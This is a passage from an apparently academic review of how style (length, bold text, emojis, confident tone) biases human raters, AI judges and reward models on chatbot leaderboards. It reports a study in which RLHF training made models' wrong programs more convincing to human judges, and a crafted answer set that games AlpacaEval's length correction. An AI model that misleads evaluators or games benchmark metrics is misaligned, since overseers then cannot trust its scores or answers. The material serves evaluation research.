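The gap between 2nd and 32nd place may not be due to style alone, because the two versions may also have differed in content. Style control accounted for only three places of that gap. The tuning may have worked through features that the operators did not yet control for, such as emojis and tone, or it may have produced answers that voters had good reason to prefer. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, and The Decoder points out that models' scores often differed only slightly.

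Arena still publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control. For search, though, it made the unadjusted ranking the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In May 2026 the company used the same kind of regression term to correct two other biases it had found in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had just been talking to. The correction for position is much easier to defend than the one for length, because an answer's position on the screen cannot make it more useful.

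### Newer evidence from Scale and Compar:IA

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from votes cast during real conversations. People use a chat application with many models, which occasionally shows them a second answer from another model. They can choose either answer or declare a tie. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These are raw rates, so they partly reflect that some models are both better and wordier.

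Scale AI then fitted a regression with terms for length, formatting and loading time, and all three were associated with winning. With all the controls applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from 1st to 4th, and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. The model o3, which often returned plain text, climbed from 9th to 5th when the company controlled for formatting alone, but returned to 9th with all the controls.

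The result for loading time is the strangest, since people presumably do not enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may unconsciously take a slow answer for a thoughtful one, in which case the wait would affect their judgment without the answer being any better. The company also allows that some unmeasured factor may explain the pattern. For example, a model that spends longer on a question may produce a better answer, and users would then be responding to the quality of the answer rather than the wait.

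The most detailed analysis so far concerns Compar:IA, the French government's comparison website. Zilinskas and colleagues reconstructed the text each user could see when voting and discarded anything the models wrote afterwards. They estimated how strongly each formatting feature was associated with winning, first on its own, then controlling for the other formatting features, and finally also controlling for length and several measures of language. All three estimates control for which model wrote each answer.

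| Change in the odds of winning per standard deviation | Feature alone | With other formatting | With length and language added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column covers 127,092 votes and the others 137,113, because some answers lacked the necessary language measurements. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore refitted the formatting regression on the smaller set to compare the estimates for bold text. The estimate was +20.4% on that set and fell to +11.0% when they added length and language. Between two equally strong models, these estimates correspond to win rates of about 54.6% and 52.6%.

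Nearly half of the apparent association with bold text was therefore shared with length and wording. The remaining 11% may not all be due to bold text, because unmeasured features that accompany bold text could account for some of it.

In the full French regression, length had an estimate of +8.3%, below that of bold text. In Chatbot Arena, length had by far the largest coefficient. The two sets of coefficients are not directly comparable, because the French team used the difference between the two answers' feature values without dividing it by their sum. The French regression also included measures of language that overlap with length.

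The largest easily interpreted estimate, +16.8%, was for variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens. This measure is almost uncorrelated with length. It may reflect good writing, but it may also reflect technical or specific terms, which would make it partly a measure of content.

When Zilinskas and colleagues left the model strengths out of the full regression, the estimate for bold text rose from +11.0% to +29.1%, and the estimate for average sentence length rose from +2.3% to +23.7%. The increases arose because the models people preferred also tended to use these styles, which explains almost all of the apparent preference for long sentences.

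Some of the more detailed results suggest that these style features may be useful to readers. Code blocks were associated with winning in coding tasks (+13.1%) and with losing in writing tasks (−6.1%), as one would expect if formatting helps only where it suits the task. But they also had an estimate of +23.2% in translation, where their purpose is less obvious, and the team sorted the tasks using an unvalidated list of keywords. The estimate for extra length was much larger among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%). This fits the idea that the first added sentences supply something the reader needs, but raters who treat length as a sign of effort might also stop noticing it once both answers are long.

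Other results look more like an influence on first impressions. In the full regression, the estimate for bold text was +15.8% when users voted after a single exchange and +3.1% when they voted after several. Users who have seen more of a model may rely less on how its answers look. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in their requests or in how good the first answers were.

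Bold text may help readers even if it wins votes by catching the eye. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies of learning materials, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved what people remembered and could apply. Those studies tested learning, not choices between chatbots, but they suggest that visual emphasis may have some use.

### What if both answers had the same length?

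AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The votes come from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, not from people. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers had the same length as the baseline's. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, they fitted

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

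The θ terms are the models' general strengths. ΔL is the difference in length, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty d_x of the instruction, which may affect the two models differently. After fitting the formula, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all the instructions.

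Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the answering model to the judge's vote. Controlling for a common cause removes an association that was never an effect, whereas controlling for a mediator removes a real part of the effect and leaves what is called the controlled direct effect. LMSYS used a very similar regression but called length a confounder. The name doesn't change the arithmetic, but anyone who calls length a mediator accepts that it affects votes and has to explain why that part of the effect is unwelcome.

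One reason for the correction was that developers could exploit the uncorrected win rate. When the team asked the same GPT-4 model for concise, ordinary or detailed answers, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that length had distorted the AI judge's ranking in a way it had not distorted the human one. It does not establish that length-corrected rankings are closer to true quality, although it is sometimes taken to, because Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time and its votes reflected whatever preference for length people have. It also does not show whether length sways people or whether it should.

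The correction can fail under a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's answers and cut all of them to a few characters except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge preferred the resulting set 3.7% of the time, but the simplest version of the correction gave it a win rate of 25.9%. Nearly all the bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed their losses to length and raised the win rate to compensate. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

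### One coefficient, three explanations

The same confusion can arise without an attack, because none of these regressions includes a direct measure of each answer's quality. Suppose two models, X and Y, are equally strong and equally wordy on average, and the longer answer wins 620 of 1,000 battles between them. If Δ is 1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when Y's is, the models' strengths cancel out and the regression gives length a coefficient of about 0.49.

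Co-occurrence could produce this result even though the models have the same strength. Each model may write longer answers on subjects where it is more accurate, so the more accurate answer in a battle would usually be the longer one. With the percentages from world A, raters who care only about accuracy would then choose the longer answer in 62% of battles. A model's strength is an average over all its answers, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model is on a particular question.

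The raters might instead favour length itself, as in world B, or the useful detail that comes with it, as in world C. The analyst would calculate 0.49 in every case, and a million more battles would make that estimate more precise without showing which case is true.

Suppose we add a model Z that knows exactly as much as X but always gives longer answers because it includes more useful detail. Suppose also that raters favour longer answers only because of such detail. Z beats X 62% of the time, a lead of 0.49 on the scale of strengths. Style control attributes this entire lead to length, so the adjusted ranking puts X and Z level, even though Z served its readers better. If raters had instead favoured longer answers only for their length, the same adjustment would have removed a distortion.

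Loading time in the Showdown data may be a real example of this problem. When Scale AI controlled for it alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from 2nd to 7th. Such versions did better than their faster counterparts on difficult prompts. If taking longer improved their answers, then controlling for loading time removed some of that improvement along with any effect of the wait on users' impressions.

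Tests that don't depend on votes might show whether style control brings rankings closer to ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, though never by enough to rule out chance. The correlation with the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

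Individual changes in rank can look more convincing. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st, where many people would expect to find it. But the index had no matching entry for GPT-5.3, so it could not confirm the move. Even a perfect match with such benchmarks would not settle the matter, because a clear layout can make an answer more useful without making the model better at mathematics.

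In large collections of votes from several websites and in more than one language, longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. Some of this association remains after allowing for which model wrote the answer. Rankings also depend on what the analyst controls for. In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. To find out whether formatting itself changes votes, they propose showing people the same content with randomly varied formatting.

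## Experiments in which people judge answers with altered style

The regressions on website votes compare answers that different models wrote on different occasions, so anything that tends to come with length can look like an effect of length. An experimenter can avoid this by taking a pair of answers that people have already judged, changing the style of one and asking for a new judgment. The question and the other answer stay the same, and sometimes the rater does too. If votes shift by more than chance would explain, something the experimenter changed must have caused the shift.

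These experiments are hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter changed. If raters prefer a longer version that is no more accurate than the original, the experiment can rule out world A, where length merely accompanies accuracy. To tell world B (raters favour length itself) from world C (length brings useful detail), we also need to know what the extra words contained.

### Lawyers judge a longer second draft

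In *JudgmentBench*, practising lawyers compared legal documents, such as checklists, client emails and draft clauses, all written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers told the model to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. A "better" document is therefore one that the model was told to write at a higher level. The instructions had some effect, since another model, GPT-5.4, preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons.

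The excellent documents were also longer, typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. To reverse this, the researchers brought back lawyers from the original study and returned to pairs they had already judged. The excellent document stayed as it was. Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one under the same quality instructions, but with a target length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

Here w_E is the number of words in the excellent document, and w_B is the number in the weaker one before the rewrite. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the target was 2,800, so the weaker document would go from 800 words shorter than the excellent one to 800 words longer. The researchers accepted the first new version that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent document.

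Twelve lawyers made 300 of these new judgments.

| Pair | Judgments | Excellent document wins at original lengths | Excellent document wins after the reversal | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

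Documents that these lawyers had usually preferred now lost more often than they won. The researchers split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

p_before = 0.5 + Q + L

p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2, or 13.3 percentage points. Adding them gives Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50, or 7.0 points. On these figures, an excellent document would beat an equally long rival 57% of the time, and length would account for about 66% of its original advantage.

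The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling the 12 lawyers and did not allow for similarities between judgments on the same task, so the real uncertainty may be greater. Because all 300 new judgments involved a rewritten document, the study can't show how far the lawyers would have changed their minds about unaltered pairs on a second look.

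The calculation also assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewrite changed nothing else that matters. Neither assumption can be tested with these data, because any two win rates yield one value of L and one of Q. If the rewrite also made the weaker document more useful, and this lowered the excellent document's win rate by 10 points, L would be only 8.3 points and Q would be 12.0. If better content accounted for the full 26.7-point drop, length would have had no effect. Stretching the weaker document could instead have made it worse. If that raised the excellent document's win rate by 5 points, L would be 15.8.

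The researchers give the same warning in general terms, saying that longer documents may contain more useful analysis and that regenerating a document to fit a word count may change its quality in other ways. They do not call the 13.3 points a length bias.

Some details of the original study suggest that the lawyers favoured longer documents partly for their length alone. They took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, although in half of the pairs the two documents differed by about 600 words or more. The researchers suggest that the lawyers may have saved time with rules of thumb such as favouring the longer document. The size of the gap in length also made no clear difference. The better document, which was almost always the longer one, won 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. Raters who merely notice which document is longer would produce similar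 results. If the lawyers chose longer documents because the extra words were useful, a large gap would probably matter more than a small one, unless the usefulness of extra detail levels off quickly.

However, a legal memo with hundreds more words will probably cover more issues, even if the model was told to be only moderately complete, and lawyers have good reason to want unusual cases covered. The experiment gives strong evidence that something about the longer drafts swayed these lawyers, but much weaker evidence about whether that influence was justified.

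### What does it mean to change the length?

Experimenters can remove bold type without changing the words, but they can't change an answer's length without changing its text, so length never gives a perfect counterfactual pair. They can lengthen an answer with padding or useful detail. They can also regenerate it at a different length, as in *JudgmentBench*, but then its facts, order and wording can all change. Cutting an answer removes information but may make the main point easier to find.

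These are different treatments, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on votes. Two experiments may get different results for "the effect of length" because they changed different things.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of longer answer. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts, and in other pairs it is more complete. A judge influenced only by length will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one influenced only by quality will choose it only in the second. Three of the judges leaned towards the elaborated answers and also picked the more complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they appeared to respond to both length and substance. These judges were language models, so the result is not evidence about people, but human raters could judge the same pairs.

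Even with this design, a rater who prefers a longer version with no new facts is not always making a mistake. A worked example or a restated conclusion may help a beginner understand without adding facts.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Tone raises the same problem, because a model told to sound more confident may also make more claims. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, dealt with this by checking the altered answers themselves. They asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do everyday tasks. In hidden instructions, they told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other hidden instructions called for either simple words, as if for a child, or technical language, as if from an expert. For some answers, the models received no style instruction.

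The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of online workers marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error.

| Instruction about tone | Answers in which raters found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
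| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters and the researchers ranked the three tones in opposite orders by factual errors. The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, and the raters found the fewest there. Assertive answers contained more errors to miss, but the raters also missed a larger share of them. In answers written with no instruction about tone, raters reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. At that ratio, they would have reported errors in about 5% of the assertive answers, but the actual figure was less than half that.

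The researchers' own rates are rough. The 300 examples were split over five conditions, or about 60 each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to fewer than ten answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, but including them did not change the conclusions much.

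Hosking and colleagues tried to change only the tone of the answers, but the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Without the researchers' checks, one might have concluded that the raters were right to trust the assertive answers more.

Complex language did not have the same effect on raters. They reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. So this experiment does not support the idea that technical language hides factual errors.

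The quality scores are closer to a preference label than the error marks are. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, while assertive and complex answers scored slightly above the rest. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and quality scores was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. In an earlier part of their study, raters reported more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different request, although the facts were no less true. This supports that possibility, because a poor overall impression seems to have affected how the raters judged the details.

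### Short and correct, or long and wrong?

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, varied accuracy and length separately. (Yang and colleagues' audit of emotion descriptions is a different paper with a similar title.) GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, and the researchers edited the answers where it had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. The major errors were obvious; for example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

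The researchers collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 online workers and 200 from 20 annotators with master's degrees, whom they call experts. They summarized the results using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

| Answer | Online workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
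| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Online workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time if a tie counts as half a win. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, and by a wider margin. Among online workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. Experts also rated short answers lower, by 133 points, but several major errors lowered their ratings by 270.

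The experiment shows that online workers' votes can favor a worse answer, but it doesn't show that length was the reason. A 50-word answer usually contains less than a 100-word one, and Wu and Aji note that their criteria included the level of detail. The workers also seem to have missed many of the errors. When asked specifically about accuracy, they gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. Someone who values detail and doesn't check facts would prefer the long, wrong answer without liking length itself.

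*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared people's preferences with an independent check of correctness, though it did not alter style on purpose. Participants chose between ChatGPT's answers and human answers from a programming forum. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 34.8% of the time, and 77.3% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. In interviews, they mentioned ChatGPT's polite language, textbook style and comprehensiveness. They still chose the human answers in most cases, and found them more concise and more correct.

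*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares people's judgments of a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback. People's error rate when judging its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Training made wrong programs more convincing, but it could have changed the code itself as well as its presentation.

### Essays of equal quality

Examiners worried about the influence of length on scores long before chatbot developers did. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied 2,389 essays that German and Swiss students wrote for an English test. English proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in professional raters' scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. But the proficiency measure combined school grades, students' confidence in their writing, and reading and listening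 tests. It did not directly measure how well students could build an argument, and a well-built argument may take more words.

In a second study, the researchers tried to hold quality constant by selecting essays instead of rewriting them. They chose 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same professional scores, and 84 trainee teachers each graded nine. The trainees gave the short essays the highest grades, with an average of 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 2.78 for medium essays and 2.70 for long ones. The difference was largest among weak essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

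These results could mean that the trainees were biased against long essays, but they could also come from fair trainees if the professionals were biased toward long essays. Suppose the professionals added half a point for length. A long essay they scored 2 would then deserve only 1.5, so an unbiased trainee would prefer a short essay that deserved its 2.

Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that untrained graders are less biased than experts, and think the experts are at least partly right to give weight to length in a timed test. Trainees may instead associate longer essays with more language mistakes. The researchers also note that greater length may make an argumentative essay better but an email worse, so neither group's approach would suit every kind of writing.

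The same problem affects any experiment on chatbot answers that uses human scores to match answers for quality. If length has already influenced those scores, answers with the same score may differ in quality, which biases the comparison. Checking quality in a way that does not depend on anyone's impression avoids this.

### Comparing judgments with the truth

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a question, a language model's answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from existing tests with known answers, so these estimates could be checked. For each question, the model's answer stayed the same while its explanation varied in length and in how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and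 short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct, even though the answer was the same and therefore no more accurate.

To test whether the explanations still helped people recognize which answers to trust, the researchers calculated how often a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. The extra words made participants more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is consistent with length influencing their judgment without giving them useful information.

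Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating that influence, although it measured confidence in a single answer rather than a choice between two. People might also value a long explanation because it teaches them something. The test shows only that the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The same study shows that tone can be useful. People trusted answers less when they sounded unsure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the tone matched the model's internal estimate of being right, participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Confident wording influenced judgment in both cases, but it gave readers useful information only when it matched the model's actual chance of being right. A reward model that ignored expressions of confidence would lose that information.

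Researchers can also test usefulness by giving people a task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on a map with the help of either a friendly or a direct chatbot. The route was the same in both versions. Among the 312 people who used a chatbot, 76% of those with the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct one. Users of the friendly version also rated their satisfaction with the conversation about six points higher, on a scale from 19 to 133.

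If these people had voted for the friendly chatbot, it would be wrong to dismiss their preference as just a liking for pleasantries. But the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when users seemed confused, and this may be what helped, rather than its friendliness. People who received plain written instructions and no chatbot did best. The two groups of chatbot users did not differ significantly in how helpful they said the chatbot had been, so a survey about helpfulness would not have revealed the difference in how well they did the task.

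In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a fictional decision about a flood-protection budget. An AI assistant argued against the experts' recommendation, using the same prepared arguments in every version. Some versions added praise and emojis, and some tailored their explanations to the person's job or hobbies. The plain version with neither feature shifted people's confidence in the experts the most, and the versions did not detectably differ in how often people changed their decisions. Positive tone and emojis tend to accompany winning answers on Chatbot Arena, but this experiment suggests that adding them does not reliably make an answer more persuasive. The scenario had no correct decision, so the experiment can't show whether any of the persuasion misled people.

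To test whether style influences judgment without making an answer more useful, an experiment would need both votes and an independent measure of usefulness. Researchers could write a padded version of an answer and have people who won't vote confirm that the facts are the same. Some participants would choose between the two versions. Others would use one version, assigned at random, to complete a task with a measurable result, such as repairing a program or answering questions about the material. If the padded version won more votes but its users did no better, then padding would have influenced judgment without improving performance.

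The experiment would also need a version with useful added detail. If that version did not improve performance either, the task might be too insensitive to detect usefulness. *JudgmentBench* does not measure usefulness independently of its votes, and Steyvers and colleagues have an answer key but did not collect votes.

The choice of task would still matter, because a quiz could miss some benefits. For example, a padded explanation might leave a nervous beginner's quiz score unchanged but make them more willing to keep learning, which might be a good reason to prefer it.

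## Experiments on reward models that learn from the labels

Reward models are much easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can have one score thousands of altered answers in an afternoon, and it will give the same answer the same score every time. But these tests don't reliably show what sways people, because a model's scores can favor a style more than its raters do, or favor one that they dislike.

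### Do reward models copy raters' taste or exaggerate it?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed reward models and people the same altered answers. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they prepared 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four openly available reward models.

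When a language model lengthens an answer, it usually changes other things too, perhaps by smoothing the grammar or dropping an odd phrase. To cancel out such changes, the researchers used double rewriting, a method from Reber and colleagues' work on measuring what reward models respond to. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Suppose that extra length adds nothing to a reward model's score but GPT-4o's general polish adds 0.3. If the longer rewrite were compared with the original, length would appear to add 0.3. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have the polish, gives the correct effect of zero.

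Double rewriting cancels only the changes that both rewrites share. In one of the paper's examples, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and jargon. The length pairs therefore don't isolate the effect of padding. The vagueness pairs differ in content by design, because one version names many topics without explaining any of them.

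The closest match between models and people was for structure. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority vote on only 12.6% of pairs. (The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the second rewrites may have kept some of their structure.)

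Reward models chose the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time, but people chose it only 33.7% of the time. Reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. These raters were online workers, and specialists might have liked the jargon better. Reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Members of the research team voted on the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. This result is weaker than the others because they knew the purpose of the study.

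Reward models can choose a feature about as often as people do and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and reward models slightly less often, but the two disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected if both chose at random. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people also disagreed with one another. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For length, the score was 71.9%, which means that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six.

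Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but the signs also differ. On average, the models favoured features that people slightly disfavoured, rather than exaggerating a human preference, though structure was the clear exception.

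### When a faithful model looks biased

These percentages can mislead, because a reward model's choice depends only on which answer has the higher score. In the imagined world B, raters pick the longer answer 62% of the time for its length alone. A reward model that learned this perfectly would give every longer answer a lead of 0.49, and would therefore choose the longer answer every time. A majority of three such raters would choose it only about 68% of the time:

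0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 ≈ 0.68

The model would look far more biased than the raters, even though its scores give exactly the right probability for each vote. Testing whether a model exaggerates requires measuring the size of the lead in its scores as well as counting wins.

This problem cannot account for the reward models' choices on length and jargon, because most of the human majorities favoured the version with less of those features, and a faithful model would have done the same. But it does affect the results in Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025). *From Lists to Emojis* tested each feature by deleting it from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. With 200 pairs per feature, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with lists 75.75%. Six other models that judge answers chose the version with emojis between 15%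 and 97.25% of the time, so they can't all have copied people's general taste.

No people judged these pairs. The researchers treat 50% as the unbiased result, which assumes that bold text and lists never help a reader. To study human preferences, they counted how often each feature appeared in winning and losing answers. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. Where GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people share GPT-4's preference for bold text and lists, though less strongly, but not its preference for emojis and links. The evidence for the conclusion about emojis is weak, since emojis were also slightly more common in winning answers in the human data (0.73% against 0.62%). Counts like these also can't separate the effect of a feature from the effects of other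 traits of the models that use it.

A reward model can have strong style preferences even when the labels are only very slightly imbalanced. One model was trained on data in which emojis appeared in 0.49% of winning answers and 0.61% of losing ones, and it chose the version with emojis 15% of the time. In a more controlled test, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold text or lists from a dataset, then added pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same answer without one. Adding enough of these pairs to make up 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

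### An error that arises after the votes

Co-occurrence and real influence both explain how people vote. When a reward model gives high scores to long answers that its raters would reject, the error arises in the model's learning instead. Correcting it brings the model closer to the raters' preferences, so it does not overrule them.

The people who voted in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues had not labelled the training data, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of raters. But in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlations with the training labels as with the new votes, which counts against this explanation for those three features. The reward models' bias toward length therefore doesn't simply reproduce an overall pattern in the labels.

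The reward model's style bias could have come from several sources. A model that measures quality only roughly may give length some weight to compensate, even if length predicts little on its own. The language model that developers build the reward model from may also have style biases. In the experiment on lists and bold text, the reward model still chose bold text 57.5% of the time after the researchers had removed every example of it, though with 200 pairs this is barely more than chance could produce.

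All four reward models learned from a collection called Skywork. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that it combines datasets labelled by people with datasets labelled by language models. A reward model could therefore have learned to favour longer answers from the language models' labels rather than the human ones.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of about 40,000 pairs labeled only by humans. Three to five people judged each pair and briefly explained their choice, and annotators for science and programming needed a relevant degree or work experience. Agreement was high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only after the researchers dropped outlying votes and pairs with large disagreements. Style could still have influenced the labels, since people who all like lists will agree with one another. On programming questions, annotators were told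 to consider whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed an established coding style. A reward model that ignored presentation would therefore miss part of what they were asked to judge.

### Four ways to train a model to ignore style

Researchers have proposed many methods for making reward models ignore style. These methods rest on different assumptions about the raters, and describing them all as "causal" can hide how different those assumptions are.

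*Beyond Reward Hacking* draws an arrow straight from length to the label. It accepts that length may really sway raters, and treats that influence as a bias to remove. The method does without counterfactual pairs, which are hard to make for length. It sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies whenever long answers as a group score differently from short ones.

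This condition differs from counterfactual invariance, which requires that an answer keep its score when only its length changes. A model could satisfy the penalty by favouring long answers on some prompts and short ones on others. If long answers are better on average, the penalty still pushes the two groups towards the same scores, so the model has to give good long answers lower scores. The paper defines "true" causality in a footnote as what the user believes to be true, so whoever sets up the training decides how to treat length.

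Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, asks a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, instead of naming features to ignore. The language model then writes better and worse versions of an answer, changing one attribute at a time. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, so the reward model learns not to reward length and layout when the content is irrelevant. What counts as spurious therefore depends on the list of attributes. The numbered steps of a recipe, for example, may count towards quality if the list includes clarity, but otherwise they are spurious by definition, whatever raters or readers think of them.

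Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, assume that an answer's content and length can be changed separately. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. A language model writes versions of A at B's length, called A′, while trying to keep A's meaning. If the reward model prefers B to more than half of these versions, the researchers conclude that length decided the original choice. They then train the reward model to prefer B to A′.

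They flagged 47.4% of 49,861 pairs by this rule. Because the researchers had removed the original labels and let a reward model choose the winners, the figure measures how far that model depends on length, not how far people do. The inference also assumes that A and A′ are equally good. A separate program checked that the shorter version, A′, kept the meaning, but if it missed the loss of a useful detail, the model's switch to B was reasonable and the training would penalize usefulness.

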